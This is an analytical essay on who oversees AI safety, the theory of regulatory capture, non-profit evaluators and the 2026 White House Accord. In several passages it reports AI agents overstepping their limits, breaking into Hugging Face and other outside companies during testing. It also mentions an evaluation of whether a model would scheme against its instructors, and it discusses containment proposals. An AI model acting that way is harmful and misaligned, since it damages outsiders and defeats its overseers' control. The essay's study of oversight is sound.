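# Non-Profit and Distributed Oversight of AI Safety, and the Risk of Capture by AI Companies

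## Who checks the safety of AI, and what capture means

Oversight of AI safety means finding out whether an AI system is likely to do serious harm, and holding the company behind it to some limit. Developers are the companies that build AI models, and frontier developers are the few that build the most capable ones, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them. An evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices. In an audit, which is narrower, the auditor uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard. A safety standard is a written rule or test that sets what counts as safe enough, or how a developer has to show it.

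Evaluators test models routinely, but Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) reports that nobody has yet settled what a rigorous AI audit involves.

### One model release

OpenAI's release of o1 in December 2024 involved most of the kinds of organizations that check AI safety. OpenAI's own staff did most of the testing. They scored the model on four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and acting autonomously). OpenAI's own policy allowed release if no score was above "medium" once safeguards were in place. Two outside evaluators studied narrower questions. Apollo Research tested whether the model would scheme against the people instructing it, and METR tested how well it could carry out tasks on its own. The AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom, government bodies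 that test models without regulating them, jointly tested its abilities in hacking, biology and software development. These outside groups contributed findings, but OpenAI made the decision to release the model, and no regulator had to approve it.

Governments have since added to this oversight, though unevenly. In June 2026 the US president ordered a voluntary program for the government to examine frontier models before their public release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Some states have gone further by requiring developers to publish transparency plans and report critical incidents. Illinois also requires safety audits, and new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. A bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would introduce independent evaluation at the federal level. Outsiders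 have found the federal review hard to judge. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish the framework it uses, arguing that Congress cannot sensibly write rules for frontier AI without seeing it.

### Non-profit, distributed, non-proprietary

An oversight body for AI can be non-profit, shared among institutions, or free of company ownership, and it can have any one of these properties without the other two. People who want independent checks on AI often ask for all three together, as if each implied the others.

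A non-profit organisation may charge fees and build up a surplus, but it has no owners to pay it to. The College Board, which runs the SAT entrance exam for American universities, is a non-profit. It is also a single organisation that owns the test, so a university that dislikes the SAT can ignore it but has no right to change it.

Distributed oversight divides power among several bodies. Moody's, S&P and Fitch, for example, all rate the same bonds, and none controls the others. All three are for-profit businesses, though, and each uses its own rating method.

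It also matters who owns the standards and tests. In 2023 Meta released CyberSecEval, a set of tests for whether a model writes insecure code or helps with cyberattacks, under a licence that lets anyone run or alter it. The tests are therefore non-proprietary for users' purposes, but Meta, a company with shareholders, alone decides what goes into the official version.

The same care helps with the organisations now competing to evaluate AI. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory, while Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for paying clients. From this a reader can tell who could keep a surplus, but not whether a second body can check their findings, who may reuse their tests, or where their income comes from. None of the three properties covers income, and a non-profit can be funded entirely by fees from the firms it examines.

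### What counts as capture

The worry behind all three demands is capture, which happens when firms steer the body that oversees them away from the public interest and towards their own. The idea comes from the study of government regulators, and its classic statement is a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase "regulatory capture" does not appear in Stigler's article.

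In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler asked what an industry would want from the state's power to coerce, which firms lack. He listed four favours: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and price-fixing. An industry usually prefers entry control to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. He concluded that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit.

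Stigler's example is truck weight limits, which every American state had by the early 1930s, when the railways were losing short-haul freight to trucks. He reasoned that if economic interests shaped the limits, states would allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks, where the average rail haul was long (trucks competed poorly over distance), and where good roads gave the public less to fear from heavy loads. In a regression across 48 states, all three factors worked in the direction he expected for four-wheel trucks, and together they accounted for about half of the variation. Texas and Louisiana provided more direct evidence of railway influence, because their limits differed in a way that is hard to explain by road damage. A truck that served only one railway station could carry 14,000 pounds, while one that served two or more, and so competed with the railway, could carry only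 7,000.

The truck study supports the claim that industries sometimes get the rules they want. Saying that this happens "as a rule" is a much broader claim. A retrospective essay in ProMarket, the online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists the "as a rule" sentence as an overclaim, first among the article's weaknesses.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that capture is often misdiagnosed because observers treat a plausible story as a demonstrated one. A quarrel between a father and son days before the father's murder would give the police reason to investigate the son, but it would not be enough to convict him.

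One of Carpenter and Moss's examples is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general. He advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railways' new regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that with age it would come to share the railways' point of view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of early capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it is an interested party's prediction, not evidence that the commission did what he predicted. They are also unpersuaded by the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who noticed that large textile firms stopped pushing for changes to a cotton-dust rule once they complied with it, and inferred that they now valued the rule as a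 barrier to newcomers. The firms could also have stopped because of inertia, public support for the rule, or the difficulty of changing anything in the American system.

Their own definition is stricter. Capture, in the wording that New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reproduces, is the result or process by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture therefore has three things to establish:

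- a public interest, stated clearly enough to measure against;
- a repeated shift away from it, in the industry's favour;
- deliberate action by the industry that produced the shift.

Suppose an evaluator drops a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, shortly after a developer complained about that test. The evaluator might have done so because of the complaint, or equally because every model now passes the test or a better one is available. To call it capture under this definition, one would want a standard, set beforehand, under which the test matters; a record of several such changes, all of which favored developers; and letters, contract terms or testimony linking the changes to pressure from the developer.

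The first item on the list, identifying the public interest, is difficult for AI. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests inferring the public interest from statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld, but the United States has little federal law on frontier AI. Experts also disagree about what such law should aim to do. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy specialists in 17 sessions and recorded 14 different goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 sessions, and no other goal came up in more than seven. A charge of capture is therefore easiest to support when the alleged damage is to safety, and harder when it is to innovation, competition or fairness.

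Wei and colleagues define capture slightly more loosely, as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence through an identifiable channel. The channels include shared backgrounds, friendships and deference to high-status experts, a kind of influence scholars call cultural capture. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among a company's own staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The choice of definition therefore matters in practice for private evaluators. An auditor who softens a report because she has come to like her colleagues has failed the public, even if nobody at the company planned it. A strict reading of Carpenter and Moss would count her as captured only if someone at the company had planned it.

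On either definition, industry influence alone does not prove capture. Regulators need to hear from developers, who know most about how the systems work, and a company can lobby hard for a rule that serves the public. Wei and colleagues found that most of their interviewees did not consider American AI policy captured, although many disliked how much influence the industry had. They held those interviews in January and February 2024, before nearly everything described below, so that finding is now of historical interest. The experts' concern about weak regulation has held up better. Most feared that AI companies would obtain weak rules or none, whereas the industries Stigler described wanted strict rules that kept rivals out.

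In 2026, METR investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. METR has said that it takes no money from frontier developers, and a spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. These ties are a good reason to read METR's findings closely and to want a second investigator, but nobody quoted in the article points to a finding that METR distorted.

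The law professor Dickinson (2026) draws a more radical lesson from Stigler in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that rules written specially for AI will mostly serve the largest companies, because those companies gain a great deal from shaping the rules while the costs are spread across everyone else. He would leave AI to the general law of injury, contract and crime. His argument depends on capture being nearly inevitable, and the evidence for that is thin. Moss and Carpenter, in the conclusion to their volume, describe capture as neither absolute nor one-dimensional. If capture comes in degrees, the design of an oversight body can reduce or worsen it. General law also often applies only after the damage is done, which is of little help when the feared harm is a catastrophe.

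### The White House Accord of September 2026

For years, mostly specialists discussed these questions. That changed after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, because the agents broke in during a cybersecurity evaluation, which meant that testing a model had harmed an outsider. Curi reported that by mid-September OpenAI had identified six more incidents and was offering a voluntary scheme for reporting them. Proposals for outside checks multiplied. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted evaluators embedded inside the companies. Others favoured an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms police themselves. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. The White House preferred to let the industry work out how to police itself, and some officials thought the existing evaluators were too close to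 the companies to be trusted.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic and Musk for xAI. Each company undertook to set up four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

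- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes what does not;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside;
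- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports of the internal teams and the auditors, and sees that the company deals with the problems they find.

The Accord is voluntary, and its signatories conceded only that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for neither a common auditor appointed by the government nor a single method of testing. Instead, the companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. Crowell & Moring point out that rivals who agree on standards may violate antitrust law, and that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow the pace of AI development.

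On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and three other officials. The group adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The group's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due in early 2027.

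On 3 December the group met the signatories, with SpaceX now in xAI's place, and they agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the White House's account. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then the companies "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet and review compliance. The dates made the promises easier to check but not enforceable. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still describes the accord as nonbinding.

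None of this amounts to capture on the evidence so far. The companies' influence over the arrangement is open. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety-test results to the government, until Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The move from compulsory reports to voluntary promises favours the industry, but it would count as capture only if the companies brought it about and it went against the public interest. The Accord provides little basis for judging the public interest, because each company hires its own auditor and sets the standards for its own controls. An auditor can truthfully report every year that a company complies, however low those standards are. Standards that the companies do not set themselves would have to come from state laws, or from Congress if it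 passes the FRONTIER Act.

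## The argument for non-profit and distributed oversight

The White House Accord lets each company choose its own auditor, which supporters of non-profit and distributed oversight consider a mistake. They argue that buyers and the public cannot judge for themselves whether an AI model is safe, and so have to rely on someone else's assessment. The developer's assessment is not enough, because the developer gains from a favourable finding and would bear only part of the harm from a wrong one. An outside overseer would be better, but any owners it has could sell it, and a single backer could pressure it. Supporters conclude that oversight should have no owners and no single point of control.

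Events in July 2026 showed how little outsiders can see of AI companies' safety problems. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody had detected those break-ins when they happened. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows about such failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. This is truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity. Customers also cannot find out whether a developer carefully tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons, though a programmer can find out in an afternoon whether the model writes good code.

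Suppose a developer worth $50 billion can earn $1 billion by releasing a model that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion and the release looks profitable. For society, the release is an expected net loss unless everyone else gains more than $4 billion from the model. An outside evaluator that wrongly clears the model has even less to lose, perhaps its reputation and a few million dollars in assets. Fear of loss is therefore a weak guarantee of honesty, so what the evaluator could gain by going easy on the developer matters a great deal.

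The owners of a commercial evaluator can gain by keeping a developer's business or by selling the firm to a developer's investors. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, points out that non-profits never face takeovers and that their board members cannot sell or transfer their control. But an overseer without owners can still come under pressure, including from governments. The Trump administration temporarily blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models. It lifted the block on 11 October 2026, as CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported.

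### Hansmann's theory of non-profits

The economic case against having owners comes from the law professor Henry Hansmann. His paper *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) argues that non-profits are common in fields such as hospitals, nursing homes and education because of contract failure, which means that an ordinary contract does not protect buyers who cannot tell what they are getting.

Suppose a nursing home charges $300 a day for care that costs $280 to provide properly. The resident is too ill to check on her care, and her family visits once a week. If the home spends only $220, its profit rises from $20 a day to $80, and the family may never find out. An owner could pocket the extra $60, but the managers of a non-profit home could not, because a non-profit is banned from paying out a surplus. Economists call this ban the non-distribution constraint. Managers who gain less from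 cheating should cheat less, and families who understand this will prefer the non-profit home. The theory also fits charities. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of a donor who might not trust a for-profit company to spend a gift on famine relief abroad, where the donor cannot observe the work.

Safety evaluation looks like a clear case of contract failure, since a careless test and a careful one can both end in "no serious problems found". But it differs from the nursing home, where bad service cheats the people who pay for it. A developer that pays for an evaluation may be happy with a weak test, and the people at risk are members of the public who never signed the contract. The non-distribution constraint protects a buyer from a seller, but it does much less for outsiders when the buyer and seller both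 prefer an easy test.

Ira Mark Ellman made a related criticism of Hansmann in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982). He argued that contract failure helps to explain non-profits that serve donors, but that those that serve customers solve a different problem. If he is right, Hansmann's theory gives more support to an evaluator that foundations or governments pay on the public's behalf, which resembles the famine charity, than to one that depends on developers' fees.

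Other critics doubt that non-profit status indicates quality at all. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the *American Business Law Journal*, notes that managers want leisure as well as income. Poor work takes less effort, so a manager who cannot keep the profits from cutting corners can still enjoy the shorter hours. A dishonest operator can also adopt the non-profit form as easily as an honest one, so customers learn little from it. This reasoning assumes that managers are fairly selfish, but Glaeser observes that people who work for non-profits often share the organisation's stated goals. Still, the critics have some empirical support. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, cite a 2008 study by Anup Malani and Guy David, who examined non-profits that mention their status in advertising and argued against the idea that the status signals quality.

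Hwang and Lund think contract failure is only part of the explanation. Foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the furniture company IKEA, whose customers can judge the products for themselves. Hwang and Lund propose that a shared purpose can replace the role of shareholders by giving managers a direction and staff a reason to work hard. They also argue that the non-profit form makes an organisation more stable, and cite a study of American hospitals in which about 0.9% of for-profits closed each year, against roughly 0.2% of non-profits. This stability would help an overseer survive periods when its findings are unwelcome. But if a non-profit's honesty depends on its purpose, the public will find that honesty harder to check, because it is much easier to look up an evaluator's legal status than to find out what its staff believe.

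The constraint also leaves other rewards in place. Non-profits can pay high salaries, and Hwang and Lund say managers of business-like non-profits are typically well paid. Boards can see salaries, so Glaeser expects staff to seek benefits that are harder to measure, including control over the work. In his model, a manager decides how much to produce and what the product should be like, such as how far a hospital should favour research. Customers pay less the further the product is from what they want. Donations also depend on the product, and staff can make the manager's life unpleasant if they dislike it. In a company, shareholders can use incentive pay to counteract pressure from the staff. Non-profits have no shareholders, so their senior staff get their way more often, especially once the organisation is rich enough to ignore customers and donors.

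Glaeser's model predicts that founding donors dominate a non-profit at first and senior staff dominate it later. In 1890 American universities freely dismissed professors who disagreed with the trustees, even about religious matters unrelated to their teaching. A hundred years later professors and senior administrators had far more control. The model also predicts that donors who want influence will choose small non-profits. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are young organisations, so if control shifts from donors to staff in the same way, their early backers have more influence now than they will later.

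Glaeser is not very worried about any of this, because non-profit hospitals and universities do their basic jobs reasonably well. He mostly credits competition for customers and donors. But when an evaluator's customers are the companies it examines, competition for their business could reward leniency. Having no owners removes one strong motive for dishonesty, but customers, donors and staff can still pull an evaluator away from the public interest.

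### Bengio's network and the scientists' letter

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research behind modern AI, applied similar reasoning to AI laboratories in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He proposed a network of laboratories across several democracies that would develop defensive AI, meaning systems able to counter "rogue" AIs that pursue harmful goals. The labs would be independent non-profits funded mostly by governments. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set their governance and safety standards, and potentially pool their computing power and some of their funding.

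Bengio proposed that these labs do research. He did not propose that they inspect developers, but his reasons for the structure also apply to inspectors. Investors would push a for-profit lab to expand its market share, which would give it a motive to keep discoveries to itself and compromise on safety. He noted that an AI that cannot act autonomously is safer but has far fewer commercial uses. He was also wary of government money, because a state might want the technology for military or economic dominance, or for use against domestic political opponents. He therefore wanted democratic governments to negotiate the funding together so that they could agree to rule out such aims.

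Bengio wanted several labs so that if one country stopped being a democracy, or one lab lost control of its AI, the others would have systems of comparable power. He wrote in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*, a short summary of the essay, that the idea "hinges on avoiding a single point of failure" and excessive concentrations of power.

Parts of the plan could work against that aim. The labs would keep their defensive methods confidential, so few outsiders could check their work. The umbrella organisation would be a point of central control that a company or government could try to capture. Bengio recognised the danger and called for multilateral checks and balances, but gave few details of how they would work. In 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build guardrails for AI agents, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey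 Hinton join global call*. It has the non-profit form he recommended, but one organisation cannot provide the protection he expected from a network.

Bengio was also among the scientists who signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), published that October in response to the break-ins. Counts of the signatures range from 406 in Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) to 463 in dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The letter is about containment, which means limiting what a model can reach and do from inside the environment where it runs. The signatories made three recommendations:

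- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should adopt strong containment at once, and disconnect those models from the internet by default.
- An international body should standardise good practice for models that need more access to the outside world, and should record and track containment failures.
- Organisations must report security incidents that involve a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make them public.

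CNA reported that the scientists also wanted independent oversight of frontier models and considered voluntary commitments inadequate, but neither statement appears in the letter. The signatories want the new body to work "for the public good", but they do not say it should be a non-profit, and they ask for a single body, whereas Bengio's essay proposed a network. The letter is therefore good evidence that many scientists want companies to disclose their failures, but weak evidence that they agree on who should own or control the overseer.

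Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did not sign. He regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as signs of an existential risk. This objection to the letter is weaker than it may seem, because the signatories wrote that one can see the incidents as lapses in standard cybersecurity, and because engineers also learn from reports of ordinary failures. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, raised a different doubt about new oversight when she told Reuters that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems.

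Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out a more distributed arrangement. National AI safety authorities would remain separate, and an international body would bring them together and ensure that each state adopts a minimum set of measures, such as model registration. In time, it could also set standards and verify that states enforce them. This plan distributes power among public authorities and does not rely on non-profits.

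### The case for other arrangements

Supporters of a public agency argue from its legal power. A non-profit evaluator can publish a finding that a model is dangerous, but it cannot stop the release. An agency can stop it if the legislature grants that authority, and voters can remove the politicians responsible for the agency. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They argue that private oversight works only with such an agency behind it. For example, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, enforces laws that Congress passed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

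Ramzanali and Lenhart also describe a government intervention made without a law written for the purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to its latest models, then lifted the restriction a few weeks later after informal negotiations. An agency working under a statute should be more predictable. It could still be captured, since Stigler based his theory of regulation on public regulators, but unlike a non-profit it would have the power to block a release, which remains its strongest advantage.

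Bengio conceded that a for-profit organisation could probably raise funds faster and from more sources than a non-profit. An evaluator that can sell shares can hire engineers and buy computing power before it earns any fees, while a non-profit has to rely on grants, loans or a surplus. Freedman and Hadfield favour the FRONTIER Act because it would create a market for independent evaluation. Under the bill, the government would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies of technical experts outside the developers, to judge whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. Freedman and Hadfield expect steady demand to attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers, who currently have no trusted outside assessment to base prices on.

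Their premises are almost the same as those of the non-profit argument, but they conclude only that the overseer must be independent of the developer, not that it must be a non-profit. Whether independence is enough depends heavily on who pays the overseer. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had privately shared with lawmakers would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that the AI safety community reacted badly to the draft and that Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it.

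Defenders of a larger role for developers point to what the companies know. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists tasks for which he thinks only a developer can take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities and monitoring how people use a model. The technology also changes faster than rules do. Ball notes that developers update their models almost weekly, and that some legal thresholds failed to cover "reasoning" models, which rely on heavy additional training after the main run, even though they were plainly at the frontier. An annual outside audit could easily describe a system that nobody uses any more.

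Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. His plan is distributed but does not depend on non-profits. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, would keep oversight closer to the industry, with a self-regulatory organisation modelled on FINRA. The chief executives of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. The developers' knowledge is a good reason to make them run tests and share the results, but a much weaker reason to let them decide which results are good enough.

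The case for a single strong body is that divided oversight leaves gaps. Anthropic found its break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed one. A body that receives every incident report can routinely connect failures at different companies, whereas five bodies that each receive one report may all treat it as an isolated accident. A developer facing several evaluators can also look for the most lenient. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales who signed the scientists' letter, compared the proposed body to the study of aviation accidents, from which the whole industry learns. He added that countries can share reports without adopting the same regulations, Arab48 reported.

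Walsh's remark suggests a possible compromise. Incident reports are best collected in one place, because each report becomes more useful as others are added. Judging whether a model is safe benefits from more than one evaluator, since a second can catch the first one's mistakes or favouritism. A single international registry could therefore operate alongside several independent evaluators, with a public agency to act on what they find. Someone who shares Bengio's worry about single points of failure could accept this arrangement, as long as the registry's owner could not suppress reports.

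### The facts on which the argument depends

Supporters and critics of non-profit, distributed oversight disagree partly about values, such as how much secrecy is acceptable. But the argument also depends on factual claims that evidence could support or undermine:

- **Non-profit evaluators reach more honest findings than for-profit ones with the same source of income.** If they do not, reformers should worry about who pays and care less about legal form.
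- **A non-profit overseer can keep its form and its mission when large sums are at stake.** OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and now runs its business through a for-profit company, is a reason for doubt.
- **Separate overseers make separate mistakes.** Two evaluators that rely on the same donor, or copy the same test, may both miss the same danger.
- **Outsiders can see enough to form their own judgement.** An evaluator with no owners still depends on the developer if the developer decides what it may examine and publish.
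- **Someone with the power to delay or stop a release acts on bad findings.** Without that, even an honest and fully independent evaluator can only warn people.

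## How companies influence the officials who regulate them

Only a government can force a developer not to release a model, so developers have good reason to influence the officials who would make that decision. They can lobby and fund campaigns, control technical information, hire from government or lend staff to it, and persuade officials to share their outlook. Most of this is legal, and much of it helps officials do their jobs, so the harmful influence is hard to separate from the rest.

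Wei and colleagues also asked about these channels in their 17 interviews in 2024. The interviewees included a serving and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at American, European and British think tanks, but nobody they knew to be working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each of them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or shaping the problems and solutions that officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and management of information in nine. Social or intellectual status and influence over the media came up in seven each. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time. The counts reflect what informed people had noticed by then and don't measure how far any channel had changed a law.

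### Lobbying and campaign money

A legislator writing an AI bill needs to know what it would do, who would oppose it and whether companies could comply. A lobbyist can answer all of this in one meeting and leave draft text behind. One of Wei's interviewees said politicians more or less have to accept such meetings, because refusing looks like a snub. The resulting changes can be small and technical. Interviewees said companies had tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced.

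The number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry had hired 85% of the 2023 total. According to one interviewee, 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with industry. Trade associations increase industry's influence. When an association opposes a rule, officials may think the whole industry agrees, although a few large members may have decided the association's position.

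Companies can also ask for different things in private and in public. Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. The draft also set such a high standard for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted the government would ever use the power. Both provisions went beyond what Anthropic had advocated publicly. Critics could object in time only because someone leaked the draft.

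Companies can also influence elected officials through campaign money, because candidates have to pay for advertising and fear the advertising that a rich opponent could buy. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One of Wei's interviewees said that many elected officials read this as a warning against any regulation of general-purpose AI. If so, the announcement could have influenced them before the firm spent anything.

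The AI industry's political spending has grown since. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees, with more than $100 million. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Because the industry is funding both sides, it is harder for any one company to dictate the result. But a politician who wants to regulate AI may now need money from one developer to withstand a campaign funded by another.

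### Control of technical information

An official who has to judge whether a model is dangerous needs facts that only the developer has. The developer can withhold them, release only the favorable ones, or choose the measure by which everyone judges safety. Several of Wei's interviewees gave examples of withholding, such as OpenAI's decision to publish less about GPT-4 than it had about earlier models. A former congressional staffer described a subtler method, in which companies move the argument into technical detail. The staffer compared it to disputing strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Officials in this position tend to lose or settle for a more moderate rule than they wanted.

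Some scholars worry about the opposite problem, that companies could swamp regulators with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) looked for signs of this in public comments. When an American agency plans a rule or wants advice, it opens a public file called a docket, to which anyone can send comments. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments from 40 AI-related dockets and used language models to extract the sources each one cited.

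Companies' comments contained less evidence than those of any other kind of organisation, though they should have contained the most if companies were swamping the agencies. At equal length, comments from governments, universities, trade associations and civil society groups cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies' comments. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate companies did. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate companies did, so companies may be leaving some of the formal argument to the associations that represent them.

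Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone probably do not let companies capture regulators through information. That is reasonable, but the study could not test whether companies withheld information. A company whose advantage lies in unpublished test results can keep that advantage by not citing them. Comments may also have little influence on rules. The researchers mention an analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

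### Staff who change sides

Governments need people who understand AI, and companies employ most of them. Companies in turn want people who know how a rule came to be written and whom to call about it. The movement of staff between government and industry is called the revolving door. Officials who hope for a job in the industry have a reason to avoid antagonizing companies, and former officials can offer employers their government contacts.

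Wei's interviewees named some cases. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. The second case is stronger evidence of influence because it involves the content of a law, while the first involves only an extra seat at a forum. But the fact that Cédric O lobbied for an exemption does not show that his time in government helped him get one.

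Companies can also fund positions inside government. The former congressional staffer said that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme regulation less likely. They might do so because they favour the industry or because they notice that a proposal would not work. The interviewees disagreed about how much the revolving door mattered in 2024, when there were few AI rules to enforce. Some expected it to matter more once there were more rules. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible experts had ties to the industry or wanted to join it.

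### Shared outlook

Companies can influence officials without paying or promising them anything, by bringing them to share the industry's outlook. Officials without a technical background want to be right about technical questions, and a famous executive can make them confident that they are. One interviewee said that politicians echo executives' views because they like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another described executives who dismissed outside experts as old and out of date and claimed that the engineers who build AI know there is nothing to fear. Officials who accept this will discount warnings from anyone who has not built an AI model.

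This kind of influence is the hardest to prove, because an official who agrees with an industry may be right. None of Wei's interviewees thought regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as one scholar believes financial regulators did with banks. Better evidence would come from inside an agency, for instance from staff who say that their managers put the industry's wishes first, and evidence of this kind exists in aviation.

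### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft but lacks the staff to check everything itself. For more than 50 years it has delegated some checks to manufacturers' employees. Under a programme it set up in 2005, Boeing ran a unit of employees, called "authorized representatives", who decided on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs met the rules. The FAA meant to delegate low-risk and familiar designs so that its own engineers could concentrate on new and safety-critical ones.

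According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft was certified, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91.

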